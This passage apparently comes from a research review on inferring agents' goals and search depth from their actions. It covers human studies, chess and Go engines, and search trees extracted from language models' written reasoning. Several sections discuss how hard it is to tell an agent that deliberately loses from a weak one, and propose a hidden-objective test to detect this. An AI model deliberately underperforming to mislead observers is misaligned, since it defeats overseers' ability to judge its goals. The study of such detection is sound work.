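In the first of three experiments by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched a dot representing an alien move towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one to four complete paths by the same alien, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

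The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning, which all assume a noisily rational agent but allow for different kinds of goal. In the first, the alien pursues a single goal throughout, so any detour is noise. In the second, it can change its goal along the way. In the third, it may have a subgoal, a place it must pass through first. The researchers also tested a much simpler rule, which picks the goal that the alien last moved towards and ignores the rest of the path. The table shows the correlation between each model's output and participants' average ratings, where 1 is perfect.

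| Task | Single goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicting a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

People's answers best fit a change of goal in the first two tasks and a subgoal in the third. They inferred a subgoal more strongly when the detour was long and when the alien passed through the same place from several starting points. This inference is reasonable for an alien in a small maze, but a deep planner may repeat a detour only as a means to its final goal, like fetching the key in the gem maze.

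The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first task, because most of the paths pointed clearly to one goal. The evidence that people consider the whole path comes mainly from a small set of trials with a gap in the wall. In these trials, the alien walked around the wall to a point where its latest move was equally consistent with goals A and B. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. To make that inference, an observer has to notice the gap and work out where it leads. A person watching a chess engine often can't make the same kind of inference, because they can't tell which shortcuts the engine could have taken but didn't.

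These correlations are also weak evidence of how rational people think the agent is. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) reports an earlier analysis of the first task. With a one-in-four chance of a new goal at each step, the correlation stayed between 0.92 and 0.98 as β rose from 0.25 to 4. Models with very different assumptions about the agent's rationality can therefore closely match people's judgments of its goal in a simple maze.

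### Recognising a goal after a mistake

The mazes in those experiments were easy enough that an agent had no reason to plan badly. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* tested how people infer the goals of agents that do plan badly. It used 16 trajectories in the Doors, Keys & Gems mazes and 16 in Block Words, some optimal and others containing mistakes. The analysis covered 18 participants for Doors, Keys & Gems and 27 for Block Words. Each Block Words participant saw ten of the 16 trajectories.

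The study's model combines limited search with occasional slips in carrying out the plan. In Block Words, it also includes temporary confusion about the goal, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". The model uses the same particle filter as Sequential Inverse Plan Search, and its goal posteriors correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the mazes and 0.86 in Block Words.

Participants' inferences differ most clearly from the noisily rational model's when the agent makes a mistake it can't undo. In one maze, the agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It spends a key on the first door without collecting the two other keys it could have reached, and then gets stuck at the second. Participants settled on the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never reach it. At the same step, the noisily rational model lowered the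 probability of the red gem and shifted towards a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

The noisily rational model makes this error because it computes the value of every state in advance. If the agent wants the red gem, opening the door makes the gem permanently unreachable, so the model gives that action a very low probability. If the agent wants the yellow gem, opening the door only adds some extra steps. Assuming more noise doesn't solve the problem. The best-fitting noise setting was already the most erratic one the researchers tried. At that setting, an action that wastes one step is only 12 per cent less likely than the best action.

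This difficulty does not arise in the limited-search model, because a short search for the red gem can end just past the first door, before the agent discovers that it needs another key.

In this example, the observers looked further ahead than the agent. They could see the second door and the missing keys, and only had to imagine someone who hadn't thought that far, which a person can do by stopping their own search early. Watching a deeper planner is much harder, because the observer would have to continue a search past the point where they normally run out of time or memory. The researchers also tried search budgets that averaged between 18 and 76 states, and the smallest fitted best in both domains, which suggests that people expect others to plan very little.

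The limited-search model did not have an advantage in every case. When the only mistakes in the mazes were slips, models without limited search fitted people's judgements slightly better. In Block Words, the noisily rational model did well even on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two actions, which is easy to explain as noise.

The researchers also asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two trajectories they saw. Participants noticed mistakes 81 per cent of the time in the mazes and 70 per cent in Block Words, and nobody reported a mistake when there wasn't one. These results are reassuring for puzzles that people can solve themselves, but they don't show that people would avoid mistaking a deep planner's good move for an error, such as a chess engine's knight sacrifice.

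### How far people look ahead

How deeply people plan gives a rough idea of which plans they could recognise in others. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated this depth from a two-player game in which players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

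The model of a player scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces, multiplying each count by a weight and adding up the results. Its search repeatedly extends whichever line of play currently looks best for both sides. It discards moves that score poorly, so it can miss a winning sequence that starts with one. Before each decision, the model also drops some of the patterns on the board at random to represent lapses of attention, and it adds noise to the scores. With settings fitted to each of 40 players, it predicted 40.8 per cent of their moves in games that hadn't been used for the fitting.

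In another experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The evaluation function didn't improve. In data from 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth, attention and the evaluation function all improved with experience.

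The best-fitting depth was between four and six moves, counting those of both players. That may overstate how far ahead people plan concretely. Noise accumulates along each line of the model's search, so the later moves are only loosely planned, and the search often continues after it has stopped changing the decision. Participants' own accounts and some earlier studies suggest smaller numbers.

People seem to look less far ahead in a game they have never played. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* used 121 variants of noughts and crosses, with different boards and rules. Its main model looks only one move ahead and scores a move a in position s by

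V(s, a) = 2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + 2^(1 − ξ)

n₁ is the length of the line that the move would create for the player. The second term rewards blocking, and n₂ is usually the length of the line that the opponent would get from the same square, minus a half. ξ is the distance from the centre of the board, scaled between 0 and 1. In a game that requires four in a row, making a line of three contributes 8 to the score, while blocking one contributes about 5.7. The player then chooses by a Boltzmann policy with β = 1.

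The study recorded 9,892 moves by 302 people, who played each game only once. On average, the one-step model assigned people's moves about 1.7 times the probability that a model searching about five steps did. The deeper model also had a more elaborate evaluation function, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. A fairer test used a three-step model with the same scoring rule as the one-step model, adding only the opponent's likely reply and the player's best move after that. It fitted people only slightly worse than the one-step model, and the difference mostly disappeared towards the end of a game, when there are fewer moves to consider. The evidence that novices look one step ahead is therefore modest when the alternative is three steps, and much stronger when it is five.

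Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, that a model with one step of search predicted how fair these games would seem to people who had not yet played them. Some participants first tried out moves on a practice board, and the play they imagined there was often far from optimal.

In the part of the later study most relevant to goal inference, 314 people watched recordings of other novices and indicated, at three points in each game, where the player should move next. Their answers were again closer to the one-step model than to the five-step model, although neither fitted well in some games where completing a line means losing. Observers of an unfamiliar game therefore seem to use a very short search to judge what a player should do.

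A deeper player can violate that expectation in two ways. In some of the positions, the five-step model strongly favoured a few good moves that novices found counter-intuitive. In others, its search showed that every move would lose against perfect play, so it spread its choices over many squares. An observer looking one move ahead might conclude that the model was making mistakes in the first case and wasn't trying to do anything in particular in the second, when it was trying to win in both.

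Practice should help observers, but slowly. Planning one move deeper after five sessions is a small gain for someone watching an engine that searches dozens of half-moves ahead along its main lines.

### Plans that observers overlook

Even without an opponent, people can miss the plan that would reveal an agent's goal. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, describe a robot that builds a key from three parts, each available in several places, to open either an orange or a green door. In one layout, the robot is following a longer route than it would need to collect the parts for the orange door, so full inverse planning infers that it wants the green door. According to Nakahashi and Yamada, people often say orange because they consider only a few easily predicted plans and miss the shorter route.

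Full inverse planning handles multiple plans by adding up their contributions to the likelihood of goal g:

P(actions | g) ∝ Σ_p P(actions | p) · P(p | g)

The sum is over every plan p that achieves the goal. The alternative model replaces P(actions | p) with P(p | actions), the probability that an observer would predict plan p from the actions so far. This change gives more weight to plans with a short remaining route.

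In a test of the two models, 47 people watched an agent collect coloured shapes and rated four candidates for the object it was trying to make. Across nine tasks, people's average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the alternative model and 0.77 with full inverse planning. Full inverse planning tended to fit worse when the agent had more kinds of parts left to collect. The researchers had chosen layouts where the models disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary situations. Some people's ratings were also closer to full inverse planning than to the alternative model.

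If the robot in the orange-and-green example plans optimally, the model that best imitates people gives the wrong answer. Nakahashi and Yamada argue that full inverse planning departs from human judgement when the actor and the observer differ in rationality. They expect this to be common, because planning towards a goal is generally easier than inferring a goal from actions. Their experiment compared people's judgements with those of models, not with the agent's true goal, so it doesn't show how often the bias causes errors.

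An observer who recognises that an agent is a better planner might look harder for a reason behind its odd moves. Whether observers recognise this depends on what makes people think an agent is intelligent. *Outcome or strategy?* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) proposes a Bayesian model of such judgements. Both outcome and strategy are problematic as evidence about a deep planner, because an observer who can't follow the strategy can't judge its quality, and the outcome may arrive only after the observer needed to know the goal. In the four-in-a-row study, 30 people familiar with the game tried to tell human play from the play of the study's own model, and were right only 55.4 per cent of the time. This was a hard test because the model was built to imitate people, but the result suggests that a few moves may reveal little about how a player thinks.

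There appears to be no published experiment in which people infer the goals of agents that plan further ahead than they can, with the answers checked against the agents' true goals. Existing studies support inverse planning as an account of how people interpret agents much like themselves, but give no reason to expect people to interpret deeper-planning agents correctly. A program fitted to human judgements could even reproduce the observers' mistakes. If people mistake a winning sacrifice for a blunder, the program that best matches their judgements will make the same mistake.

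## Inferring what game-playing engines are after from their moves

Chess and Go engines could provide the missing experiment, because they play far better than people, their operators decide how long they search, and anyone can have them play thousands of games. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) put the best chess engines above 3200 Elo, when the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, was at 2850. A player rated 350 points above an opponent should score about 88 per cent. Engines can also report a value for every legal move at every depth of their search, as *A Chess Firewall at Zero* (2016) explains, so an observer can check what an engine would have played if it had stopped sooner.

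The drawback is that a chess engine's final goal is already known. If the prior gives winning a probability close to one, an observer can learn little more about that goal from the moves. The observer can still try to infer how the engine scores positions and how far it searches, which are part of the planner model. The observer can also try to infer how much the engine values a draw, and whether it tries to win by a large margin or only to make winning as likely as possible. These belong to the reward function, so they are the closest that ordinary engines come to having goals an observer might get wrong. Most of the research has been about the planner.

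An observer can infer little about how an engine plans from its strength. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) estimates that Garry Kasparov examined at most three to five positions a second in his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million. But the match was close: Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and three were draws. The two players had the same goal and similar strength, yet their search speeds differed by a factor of at least 40 million.

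### Rebuilding an evaluation function from an engine's scores

An engine's evaluation function is easiest to recover when the engine displays its scores. In *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization*, David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2008) treated the evaluation function of one chess program, Falcon, as unknown and tried to find settings for another, Maestro, that would reproduce Falcon's scores. The two programs searched in the same way, but Falcon was stronger and had more than 100 parameters in its evaluation function, while Maestro had fewer than 40.

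A genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random settings for Maestro, so the first versions did not even score a queen above a pawn. It repeatedly kept and recombined the settings whose scores came closest to Falcon's. After 300 rounds, which took less than eight minutes, the best setting's scores differed from Falcon's by an average of 30 centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, on 5,000 positions not used in the tuning. Maestro had lost a 300-game match to Falcon by 199 points to 101 with its original, hand-tuned settings, but lost by only 151.5 to 148.5 with the new ones.

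The fitted function is a good substitute for Falcon's, but its average error of 30 centipawns is enough to change which of two similar moves looks better. Falcon also searched two half-moves ahead before giving each score, while Maestro's function was fitted to match that score without searching. The fitted parameters therefore reflect a little of Falcon's search as well as its evaluation function, so reading them as a record of what Falcon values in a position would be slightly wrong even if the fit were perfect.

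### Learning from moves alone

Most agents don't display a score, so an observer has to work from their actions. In *Simulating Human Grandmasters*, David, van den Herik and colleagues (2017) fitted a similar 35-parameter evaluation function to the moves of human grandmasters. They took one position from each of 10,000 games, always with the eventual winner to move, and used half for fitting and half for testing. The program looked one half-move ahead, chose the move that led to the best-scoring position, and got credit only if the grandmaster had played the same move.

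The best function matched 30.7 per cent of the test moves, compared with about 3 per cent for a random guess among the 35 or so legal moves in an average position. When the researchers combined the function with a full search, the resulting program scored 254.5 points to 245.5 against Crafty, a program descended from a two-time computer world champion.

The researchers repeated the fitting ten times from different random starting points. The resulting programs were about equally strong, but they had different parameter values and somewhat different styles of play. An observer trying to infer how much grandmasters care about king safety could therefore have got ten different answers that fit the moves about equally well. This is the identifiability problem in real data, and it arose even though the observer assumed a single search depth throughout.

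In a second stage, the researchers had the ten programs play one another and recombined the most successful ones. The resulting program beat Crafty by 304.5 points to 195.5. This stage made the program a better player but not a better account of the grandmasters, because its moves were not compared with theirs.

In 2008, David and colleagues proposed identifying an anonymous player by fitting a function to each candidate's past games and seeing whose function agreed best with the new game. This is inverse planning with a list of players in place of a list of goals. But when they later fitted functions to the games of individual grandmasters, preliminary tests showed no benefit. They concluded that a search of one half-move could capture only a generic grandmaster style. According to *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), more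 recent models fitted to individual players do predict their moves better than general ones.

Counting exact matches also wastes information, since a player who chooses one move has rejected all the others. Comparison training, which Gerald Tesauro developed for chess programs, uses those rejections. It adjusts the evaluation function until the expert's move scores higher than the alternatives after a short search. Kunihito Hoki used a related method for Bonanza, the program that won the 2006 World Computer Shogi Championship. In simplified form, the method minimises a penalty for each position:

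Σ_m T(V(m) − V(m*))

Here m* is the move the expert played, the sum runs over the other legal moves m, and V is a move's value after the search. T is a smooth step that rises from zero to one, so the penalty is large when many rejected moves score above the expert's. Only differences between moves count, so adding the same amount to every position's score does not change the penalty. Because V comes from a search, the best-fitting evaluation function depends on the search depth the observer assumes.

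None of these methods infers how deeply the expert searched. David, van den Herik and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs*, tuned their program's search as well as its evaluation function, but they tuned the search on tactical test positions, not the grandmasters' games.

### Inferring depth and evaluation together

Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M∗ Algorithm*, modeled an opponent as a search depth and an evaluation function, and tried to learn both from the opponent's past moves. If the observer knows the evaluation function, finding the depth is simple in principle. The observer computes the move each depth would lead to and picks the depth that matches the most past moves. When both are unknown, different combinations of depth and evaluation function can explain the same moves.

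Their program needed only a few examples to learn a model that agreed almost perfectly with a fixed opponent, provided it already had a list of features that included all the ones the opponent used, such as the number of each kind of piece. Restricting the evaluation function in this way removes much of the ambiguity, but near-perfect agreement on moves still doesn't guarantee that the inferred search depth is the true one.

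An observer often can't list in advance the features a modern engine uses to evaluate positions. Lai's Giraffe, for example, learned which patterns matter in a position by playing against itself.

An annotated list of *online papers* on machine learning in games summarises the first version of this work, which tested programs with a perfect model of their opponent in draughts and noughts and crosses. The model helped most when the program using it was stronger than its opponent, and overestimating the opponent did harm. Someone watching a superhuman engine is the weaker player, which is the less favourable position. In *Nosce Hostem*, Donkers (2003) concludes from experiments in several games that searching with an opponent model is less widely applicable than earlier work had suggested.

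### The trace that depth leaves in a move

A single move can be evidence of how deeply an engine searches if the move's value changes as the search deepens. For example, a shallow search can undervalue a sacrifice because it stops before the compensation, or overvalue a move into a trap because it misses the refutation.

Regan gives an example from the 2008 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand. On his 29th move, Kramnik made a capture that seemed to leave him a pawn ahead. Stockfish also rates the capture as good for Kramnik at depths 9 to 14, but at depth 15 it finds that five moves later Anand has a knight move that lets one of his pawns promote. Kramnik resigned soon after Anand played it. If Kramnik was trying to win, his capture suggests that he saw only roughly what Stockfish finds at depths 9 to 14.

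The capture would fit equally well with a player who saw the knight move and wanted to lose. Nobody considers that explanation for Kramnik, because everyone knows he wanted to win. An observer of an unfamiliar agent would need other moves to rule out that explanation, preferably from positions where the best move is the same at every search depth. In those positions, a short-sighted player who wants to win plays the best move, while a far-sighted player who wants to lose avoids it.

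It is much harder to estimate a player's depth from a whole collection of moves. Regan's statistical model of a chess player begins with a term for each legal move i:

u_i = exp(−(δ_i / s)^c)

δ_i is how much worse the move is than the best one, on an adjusted scale. The parameter s measures how small a difference the player can detect, and c how well the player avoids large errors. For example, if s is half a pawn, a move that is half a pawn worse than the best gets 0.37 whatever the value of c. A move that is a whole pawn worse gets 0.14 when c is 1 and 0.02 when c is 2. The model turns these terms into a probability for each move.

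Regan added search depth to the model by giving each player a distribution over depths and averaging the terms over it, using the engine's values at each depth. The fitting failed: there were many local optima, and from many starting points the estimated depth drifted towards zero while s and c took wild values, however skilled the players were. Regan suspected that the noisy values at the lowest depths sometimes happened to match the moves. The latent inference budget model did fit search budgets to human chess moves, but only with the evaluation function fixed and the players grouped beforehand.

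Regan later decided that the idea itself was wrong, because how far a player looks depends mainly on the position. His collaborator Tamal Biswas measured how much a move's value "swings" with search depth. Players rated about 2700 found the best move 70 per cent of the time when its value rose little as the search deepened, and 30 per cent of the time when it rose a lot. This is direct evidence that strong human players tend to miss moves that only a deep search can justify, so they may well not recognise the purpose of such a move when an engine plays it.

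Biswas and Regan also found a way to estimate depth from mistakes. They took moves whose value fell as the search deepened and compared their average value with that of the best moves in the same positions. The mistakes looked better in a shallow search, but at some depth the order reversed. They named this crossover the depth of satisficing, because players seem to have stopped searching once a move looked good enough. In a data set of more than 17,500 games and 1.08 million moves, the crossover was near depth zero for novices, rose steadily with rating, and was barely above ten for the best players. It was shallower when players were short of time. In *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, Biswas and Regan also apply related measures to games played by computers.

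This method needs a reference engine that searches deeper than the player, since otherwise the observer doesn't know which moves were mistakes. For a superhuman engine, the best available reference may be the same engine with more time. That would expose errors caused by stopping too soon, but it could miss errors in the evaluation function, which both searches share. The method also assumes that the player was trying to win, so it would treat deliberately losing moves as failures to search deeply enough.

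### Ranking players is not inferring goals

A weaker program can sometimes judge how well a stronger player plays. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess program Crafty, searching to a limited depth, to rank the world champions by how far their moves fell short of the ones it rated best. José Raúl Capablanca came first. Critics objected that the champions were better players than this version of Crafty, but in later work the clearest differences between players persisted with other engines and shallower searches.

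This can work partly because a ranking uses only averages. If the weak engine wrongly marks about one good move in fifty as a mistake for every champion, all their scores drop by a similar amount and the order stays the same. The method is less reliable for a player whose style leads to more moves that the engine misjudges.

Averaging doesn't help goal inference in the same way, because it can hide the most informative moves. A knight sacrifice has little effect on a player's average over a thousand moves, but it may be the only move that shows whether the player wants checkmate or material.

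Skill estimates and goal inference also explain the same evidence differently. Models such as Regan's assume that the player wants to win and attribute every departure from the best move to limited ability, so they will underrate a strong player who deliberately loses. Inverse planning usually assumes a certain level of ability and attributes the departures to the goal. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the skill has to consider both and look for a pattern in the mistakes. A weak player should make fewer errors in easy positions, while a player who wants to lose can do so most efficiently there.

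### A shallower engine is not a model of a person

If search depth were the main difference between engines and people, an engine limited to a shallower search should choose much the same moves as a person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this with games from the website Lichess. They sorted players into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and took about 500,000 positions from each group. They recorded how often versions of Stockfish limited to different depths chose the move the person had played. The table shows the results for players rated about 1900, the group whose moves every version matched most often.

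| Stockfish's depth limit | Share of human moves matched |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1% |
| 5 | 35.4% |
| 9 | 39.8% |
| 11 | 40.6% |
| 15 | 41.1% |

Depth 1 matched people better than depth 5, and depth 15 matched them better than either. The strongest versions gave the best predictions even for weak players, although they play much better than those players do. No depth limit made the engine match weak players better than it matched strong ones. Reducing an engine's depth makes it lose more often, but it doesn't make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

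An observer using inverse planning can't turn a model of people into a model of an engine just by increasing the assumed search depth. Similarly, people watching an engine are unlikely to understand it just by imagining themselves with more time to think. They would also need to know how the engine scores positions.

The researchers' own program, Maia, predicted human moves much better. They trained a version for each rating group on 12 million human games, and the best accuracy of each version they report was between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent. Maia chooses moves directly from a neural network. Adding a small tree search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although engines with a similar design rely on search for their strength. Maia has no separate component for the player's goal, so an observer can't use it to predict how a person rated 1500 would play if they wanted a draw.

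The study also measured how often the engines chose the same move, which gives an idea of how much moves can differ between engines with the same goal. Stockfish at depth 5 and Stockfish at depth 15 have the same goal and use the same evaluation function, yet they agreed only 47 per cent of the time. Depths 11 and 15 agreed 69 per cent of the time. The strongest version tested of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, agreed with Stockfish at depth 15 in 47 per cent of positions. Many of these disagreements are probably between moves of similar value. Even so, an observer who treated every unexpected move as evidence of a different goal would soon conclude, wrongly, that two engines with the same goal had different ones.

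Engines and people also differ in how well they follow up a move. An engine's evaluation of a move assumes that the engine will find the best continuation. A person may not find it, so the best move for an engine can be a poor one for a person with the same goal. Narayanan and colleagues used this difference to choose better hints for chess players. They trained a network on 256 million positions from human games to estimate the expected result if a player of a given rating makes a certain move and then continues as such players usually do. In 600 games by 20 people, hints based on this estimate improved the results of weak and intermediate players. For strong players, they worked about as well as hints from Stockfish.

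Likewise, observers who judge an engine's move by how they would fare in the resulting position are calculating Q for themselves rather than for the engine. They may find the line the engine intends to play but reject it as reckless because they couldn't defend the position themselves.

### Winning by half a point

Some observers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, assigned it the wrong reward function. DeepMind trained it to win, with no extra reward for winning by more points. When AlphaGo was ahead near the end of a game, it often chose safe moves that gave up some of its lead. These moves looked like mistakes to commentators who expected a strong player to keep as many points as possible, but AlphaGo was making its victory more certain. In May 2017 it won its first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

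Maximizing the expected margin and maximizing the chance of winning can favor different moves. As an invented example, suppose a safe move wins by 1.5 points with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses by 5.5, while an ambitious move wins by 12.5 points with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses by 10.5. The ambitious move has the higher expected margin, 11.35 points against 1.43, but the safe move is more likely to win.

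An observer who considers both goals can learn which one the engine has, while one who considers only a large margin has to treat the safe move as a blunder that lost ten points. Under a Boltzmann policy, β might be 0.5 per point if the engine's goal is a large margin and 50 per unit of probability if its goal is to win. The safe move then has a probability of 0.007 under the first goal and 0.88 under the second, so seeing it once multiplies the odds that the engine's goal is to win by more than 120.

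That figure depends heavily on β. Points and probabilities are different units, so the observer must choose a separate β for each goal, and the rules of Go don't determine how the two should compare. Halving the β for points reduces the shift to about 11 to one. The conclusion would usually still hold, because the engine will make the same kind of choice in many endgames. In a close game, however, the move that gains the most points is often also the one most likely to win, so the observer learns nothing from it about which goal the engine has.

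AlphaGo's observers failed to understand its safe moves because they hadn't considered the right goal, not because they couldn't search far enough. They could often count the points a move gave up, and by the end of the game a professional could do most of the calculation. Once they knew that AlphaGo's only goal was to win, by any margin, the safe moves made sense without any deeper search.

In chess, however, no number of moves could reveal whether a conventional engine maximises its score or the chance of winning that the score represents. Lai points out that a chess engine's score needs only to rise as the chance of winning rises. It doesn't measure a final margin. Conventional engines choose moves only by comparing scores, so any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves their choices unchanged.

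A player's errors can reveal the scale even when the best moves can't. Regan reports that players' average results from positions with a given engine score v follow a logistic curve almost exactly:

L(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

The constant a depends on the engine's units. If a is 1 per pawn, losing half a pawn in a level position lowers the expected result by 12 percentage points, while losing half a pawn from a lead of five pawns lowers it by only 0.4 points. A player who cares about the result has much less reason to avoid the second error. Regan, Biswas and Zhou, in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that the average error per move, measured in engine scores, grows as either side's advantage grows, and much more sharply for people than for computers. We would expect this pattern from players who care about winning rather than about the engine score, but it could also come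 from carelessness in positions that already seem decided.

### How much an engine wants a draw

Some chess engines have a setting called contempt, which changes how much they value a draw. Engines therefore differ in this part of their goal, and an observer can try to infer it. Let a win be worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw D. Suppose the engine can either repeat moves, which leads to a draw, or play on and win with probability p, otherwise losing. It should play on if p is greater than D. If it plays on at p = 0.45 but takes the draw at p = 0.35, its value for D lies between those two numbers, and more such choices will narrow the range.

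The observer needs to know the engine's own estimate of p, which a shallower search may not reproduce. Suppose the engine values a draw at the usual 0.5 and searches deep enough to find that its chance of winning is 0.6, so it plays on. An observer with a shallower search puts that chance at only 0.4 and concludes that the engine values a draw at less than 0.4. The observer has mistaken the engine's more accurate estimate for a willingness to take risks to avoid draws.

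The error would usually go in this direction if the engine plays on mainly because it has found something the observer missed. Watching more games wouldn't correct the error, but the observer could use endgames with few enough pieces for a computer to have solved them completely. For ordinary engines the true result of these endgames is certain, so the observer would need an opponent with a known rate of errors to create a real gamble. A simpler check is to make the observer's program search deeper. If the inferred value of D then moves towards 0.5, at least part of the apparent dislike of draws came from the observer's limits.

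### A test with the objective hidden

In all of these studies of engines and expert players, the researchers knew or assumed that the player wanted to win. None of them ran Bayesian goal inference on a superhuman engine while hiding its goal from the observer. The components for such a test exist, and it would show whether the method works on a superhuman planner, which simulations in small mazes can't show.

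An experimenter would first train engines for different objectives. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to a rating of 3000, so training five engines would take about 60 million. The five objectives could be winning as usual, winning with draws counted as losses, winning with draws counted as wins, capturing as much material as possible, and losing. All five engines should train and play against the same ordinary opponent, because two engines both trained to lose would be playing a different game. In Go, the experimenter could begin with KataGo, an open-source program that already has settings for how much weight it gives to points in addition to winning.

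The observer would see only moves from the middle of each game. The final result would give away too much, since an engine that loses every game to a much weaker opponent is probably trying to lose. The observer program would need a suitable evaluation function for each goal on its list. It could then infer the goal with search budgets ranging from the engine's own down to a thousandth of it. The main measurement would be the probability it assigns to the true goal after 10, 100 or 1,000 moves. People of different playing strengths could do the same task.

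The positions need careful selection, because the candidate goals may rarely favour different moves. Suppose two goals favour the same move in 38 of the 40 positions where an engine has to move. In each of the other two, a good planner model gives the engine's actual move a probability of 0.6 under the true goal and 0.1 under the rival, so together the two moves shift the odds by 36 to one towards the true goal. If a shallow planner model swaps those probabilities, the same moves shift the odds by 36 to one towards the rival. The two models make identical predictions for 95 per cent of the moves, so their overall accuracy would hardly show which one to trust.

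Three comparisons would help explain the observer's errors. Testing it on two separately trained engines with the same goal would show how often it mistakes a difference in style for a difference in goals. Testing it on engines that play to win but have small search budgets would show whether it can distinguish weak play from a different goal. Leaving the true goal off the list in some trials would show whether it becomes uncertain or confidently picks the nearest alternative, as AlphaGo's commentators did.

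The experimenter could separate the effect of search depth from that of the evaluation function by running the observer twice, once with the engine's own evaluation function and a shallow search, and once with a cruder function and a search as deep as the engine's. The earlier simulations in Block Words suggest that the cruder function would harm the observer's inferences more. The result could be different in chess, where the gap in search depth between engine and observer would be much larger than in any of those simulations.

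The experimenters would know which objective each engine was trained on but not what it had learned to value, so they should first test each engine in positions where its objective requires an unusual move. Engines that choose moves from a network alone would be harder to use, because chess networks can do some look-ahead internally and the experimenters couldn't set its depth.

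## What reasoning traces and network activations show about an agent's search

A conventional chess engine reports its search depth, but a neural network that picks its moves directly has no depth setting to read. Watching more of its moves may not help, since a shallow search with a good evaluation function can produce the same moves as a deep one. An observer with access to the system can look for the search itself. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and anyone who can run a network can record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If these records showed how far an agent looks ahead and how it scores positions, the observer would not have to infer them from its moves.

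### Search trees in written reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play a tournament of four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to estimate human planning depth. Each pair of models played four games. A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before answering. The analysis used the 9,696 complete traces from 14 of the models, because developers release only summaries for the other 13, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

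GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. Each move the player considered became a branch, each reply it considered became a branch off that one, and so on. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves named in the text. A person also built trees for 140 traces. The two versions had the same maximum depth in 98.6 per cent of cases and matched completely in 75 per cent, and most of the mismatches were small.

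The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 half-moves, depending on the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated four to six for people, but they inferred this from moves, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers allowed for this, searching deeper made no measurable difference to the win rate.

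Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the tree determined the move. They scored positions with an evaluation function that counts lines of pieces and rewards closeness to the centre, and compared several ways of using those scores. The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards. The myopic model scores only the position right after each candidate move. A third model mixes the two:

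V(s) = (1 − w) · h(s) + w · max V(s′)

Here h(s) is the evaluation of position s, and s′ ranges over the positions that follow s in the written tree. When it is the opponent's turn, the maximum becomes a minimum. Setting w = 1 gives the full-tree model, and setting w = 0 gives the myopic one.

The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough usable traces. When only one model predicted a move correctly, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted w was close to zero for every language model. To check the method, the researchers simulated players of both kinds, and the fitting identified the right kind in both tests for 12 of the 13 language models. With a more generic evaluation function, the myopic model still fitted better, but w rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and two settings of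 GPT-OSS-120B. So even an observer who has the search tree needs the right evaluation function to tell how much of the tree the agent used.

The researchers also cut passages out of traces from three of the models and made each model choose again from what was left.

| Text missing from the trace | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
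| The final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that mention only the chosen move restored | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the opponent's replies also restored | 2.1–3.7% |

The written reasoning therefore affects the choice, but the models hardly needed the deeper parts. The test counts a remark such as "this move looks strong" as shallow even if the model wrote it after working through the replies, so restoring the remark could bring back a conclusion that the deeper search had produced. The comparison of choice models avoids this problem because it scores positions from the board, not from the model's comments.

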